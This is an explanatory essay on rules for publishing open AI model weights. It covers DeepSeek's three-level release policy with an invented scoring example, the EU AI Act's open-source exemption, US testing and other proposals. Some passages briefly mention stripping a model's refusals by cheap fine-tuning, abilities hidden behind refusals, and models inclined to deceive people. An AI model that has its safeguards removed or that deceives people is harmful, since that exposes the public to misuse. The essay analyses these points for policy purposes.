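A developer could instead remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. To do this by filtering the training data, the developer would have to retrain a finished model. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe newer research that tries to put selected abilities into separate modules during training. The developer could then leave the exploit-writing module out of the download. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Testers would also have to attack the reduced model as hard as they attack the original, or developers could claim to have removed an ability that was easy to restore.

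Structured access usually means vetted customers use the model through a server. A developer can also give approved researchers the weights, which is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum.

Withholding a model entirely burdens lawful users more than any other restriction, so it needs the strongest evidence. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary precautions, but yellow models only in stages or with restrictions. Developers must suspend the release of red models until the models are re-evaluated. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and defenders have to limit the damage.

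### Appeal and expiry

An unfair test could keep a harmless model from the public for months, so the developer needs a way to challenge it. Courts can check whether an agency followed the rule, but judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model's exploits work. A second test by different people might be more useful. The developer shouldn't be able to release the weights while it waits for a decision, because it couldn't recall them if it lost.

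An expiry condition keeps a release rule from outlasting its purpose. A fixed date is simple, but an open model equivalent to the restricted one may appear long before then. The rule could instead lapse when such a model appears, but this would let one reckless company end the restriction for all its competitors. Somebody would also have to decide whether the two models were equivalent, using imperfect tests.

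### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its release rule. The rule binds only DeepSeek, and the company wrote it while promising to keep publishing open weights, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company classifies a model separately in each area instead of using its overall ranking. Automated AI research isn't one of the four areas, though DeepSeek might consider some of its dangers under loss of control. Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that openness increases that risk.

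DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the closed frontier:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, reduces the risks and gets approval from its ethics committee |
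| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless its analysis confirms a sufficient safety margin and it records this internally |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards, according to Exame (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*, 2026).

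DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, so it may offer a model on its own servers but withhold the weights. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), it must test every model it intends to open in all four areas, without the service's filters. The press accounts don't mention adversarial fine-tuning. If DeepSeek leaves this out of its tests, a model's refusals could hide an ability that a skilled team would easily recover.

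The company also tests a model's tendencies. 刘 reports that it distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction helps prevent accidents, since most users won't try to make a model deceptive, but it protects much less against misuse because a person with the weights can change the model's inclinations.

### A model that leads in only one area

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is worse than open rivals at biology but better than them at hacking. Closed models are better at both. These invented scores are out of 100:

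| Area | Best open rival | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 55 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 75 | 62 | L2 |

Suppose too that the new model trails open rivals in manipulation and loss of control, so it is at L1 in both.

DeepSeek can't publish the biology ability under the easier L1 conditions and hold back the hacking ability, because both are in the same weights. The whole model has to meet the L2 conditions. DeepSeek would test it without filters, compare its hacking ability with the red line, try to reduce the danger and ask the committee for approval. The committee might approve a staged release that gave security companies the model first. DeepSeek could sell API access in the meantime if the model passed the separate assessment for it.

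The L1 result in biology means that an attacker could already download a better model, not that this one is safe. If a score of 40 were enough to help a novice make a weapon, both models would be dangerous, and only the ordinary safety assessment could block the new one's release.

The L2 result in hacking determines how closely DeepSeek should examine the model, but not whether to publish it. That depends on the red line, the score at which serious danger begins. If the red line is 60, the model is already past it, but if it is 90, even a model that scored 76 and reached L3 might have a comfortable margin.

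### When the thresholds move

If a rival publishes an open model that scores 65 on hacking, DeepSeek's model drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it still scores 62. This makes some sense, because attackers would then have a better alternative.

Over several releases, however, companies could keep raising the level at which they examine each other's models. If the best closed model's score rose from 75 to 90, DeepSeek's next model could score 85 and still avoid L3. Publishing it would raise the open-weight reference to 85, and a rival with the same policy could then release a model that scored 84 under the L1 conditions. Every company could follow its policy while open models became steadily more dangerous, and only a fixed red line would prevent this.

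The thresholds can also become stricter even if the danger hasn't changed. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If closed companies slow down, an open developer can catch up with the frontier, and its model can reach L3 when it would otherwise have been at L2.

For now, L3 may rarely apply, because open models usually trail closed ones by some months. Whether it applies depends largely on how finely DeepSeek divides each area. A single average for hacking would probably put GLM-5.3 at L2. A separate measure for finding known flaws would put it at L3, because Z.ai's tests show it ahead of leading closed models at that skill. Averaging could hide a dangerous skill, but measuring skills separately could hold back a model over one that mostly helps defenders.

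### A company that judges itself

DeepSeek chooses the tests, sets the red lines and decides whether a model is far enough from them. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, law, products and operations. 刘 says the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

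The policy's weakest part is its condition for publishing at L3. The company has to record a safety margin, but an internal record doesn't let anyone else check whether the margin is large enough. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion still at an early stage. That is an honest description of the evidence, but red lines with this basis leave the committee free to approve almost any model it wants to publish.

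Self-judgement could also make the policy too strict. Inc. Russia points out that withholding the strongest models could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own cloud service. A company that wanted to charge for a model could cite safety as the reason for keeping it closed, and outsiders would find that claim just as hard to check.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and 程 reports that Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. DeepSeek also promises a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, with every general-purpose model. This would improve on common practice in China. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis that found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. But a commissioned evaluator can't block a release, and a model card helps the public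 only if it appears early enough for someone to object.

### Public rules and proposals

The European Union's AI Act gives some open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from this documentation requirement if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model, and its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

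The EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are open. The compute threshold is broad because it can cover a large model with no unusual skill at weapons development or hacking.

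The Act also lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the European Commission designates a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than size, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can restrict a model or require its withdrawal from the market, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

Someone who modifies an open model can become legally responsible for it as a new provider, but only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidance suggests treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who make a model more dangerous will usually fall outside this rule.

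The voluntary American testing programme reportedly leaves out Chinese open-weight models, so it does not test them before release, the only time when testing could prevent publication. American officials can still download and examine a Chinese model after it is published, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can use the results to warn hospitals and software companies about the capabilities attackers now have.

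Amodei wants compulsory tests, but a rule would still have to define which models are "sufficiently capable" to need them. A low threshold could impose expensive tests on hundreds of harmless models, and a high one could miss a small model with a dangerous skill.

The same test could also be harder for open models to pass, because a closed model might pass thanks to its filters, while an open model with the same abilities would have to pass without them. That difference is justified when filters prevent misuse, but it would give companies such as Anthropic an advantage, so the tests of closed models' filters should be just as demanding. An American requirement would also be hard to enforce against a company that publishes its weights from China.

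The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed a safe harbour for scheduled open releases, which would protect developers from certain legal penalties if they met set conditions. This could encourage developers to announce a release in advance, giving defenders a date to prepare for. The conditions would need to be strict enough that the law didn't protect companies that published dangerous models, but not so demanding that developers ignored the safe harbour and risked legal penalties in court.

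| Rule or proposal | Capability | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, loss of control | Ability compared with open and closed rivals | DeepSeek | Extra checks at L2; no open weights at L3 without a safety margin | Company policy, published 3 December |
| EU AI Act | General "high-impact" capability | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, or designation | European Commission | Open models lose their exemption and must meet safety duties | Law; duties began in August 2025 |
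| US testing programme | Dangerous capabilities of frontier models | A company agrees to take part | Government tests, but companies choose whether to join | Testing before release; Chinese open-weight models reportedly left out | Voluntary; omission reported in August |
| Amodei's proposal | Serious dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | A model is "sufficiently capable" | Compulsory tests would inform the decision | Restrictions would depend on the results | Proposal, made in July |
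| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Whatever its conditions cover | A developer schedules an open release | The developer chooses whether to use it | Legal protection if it meets the conditions | Proposal |
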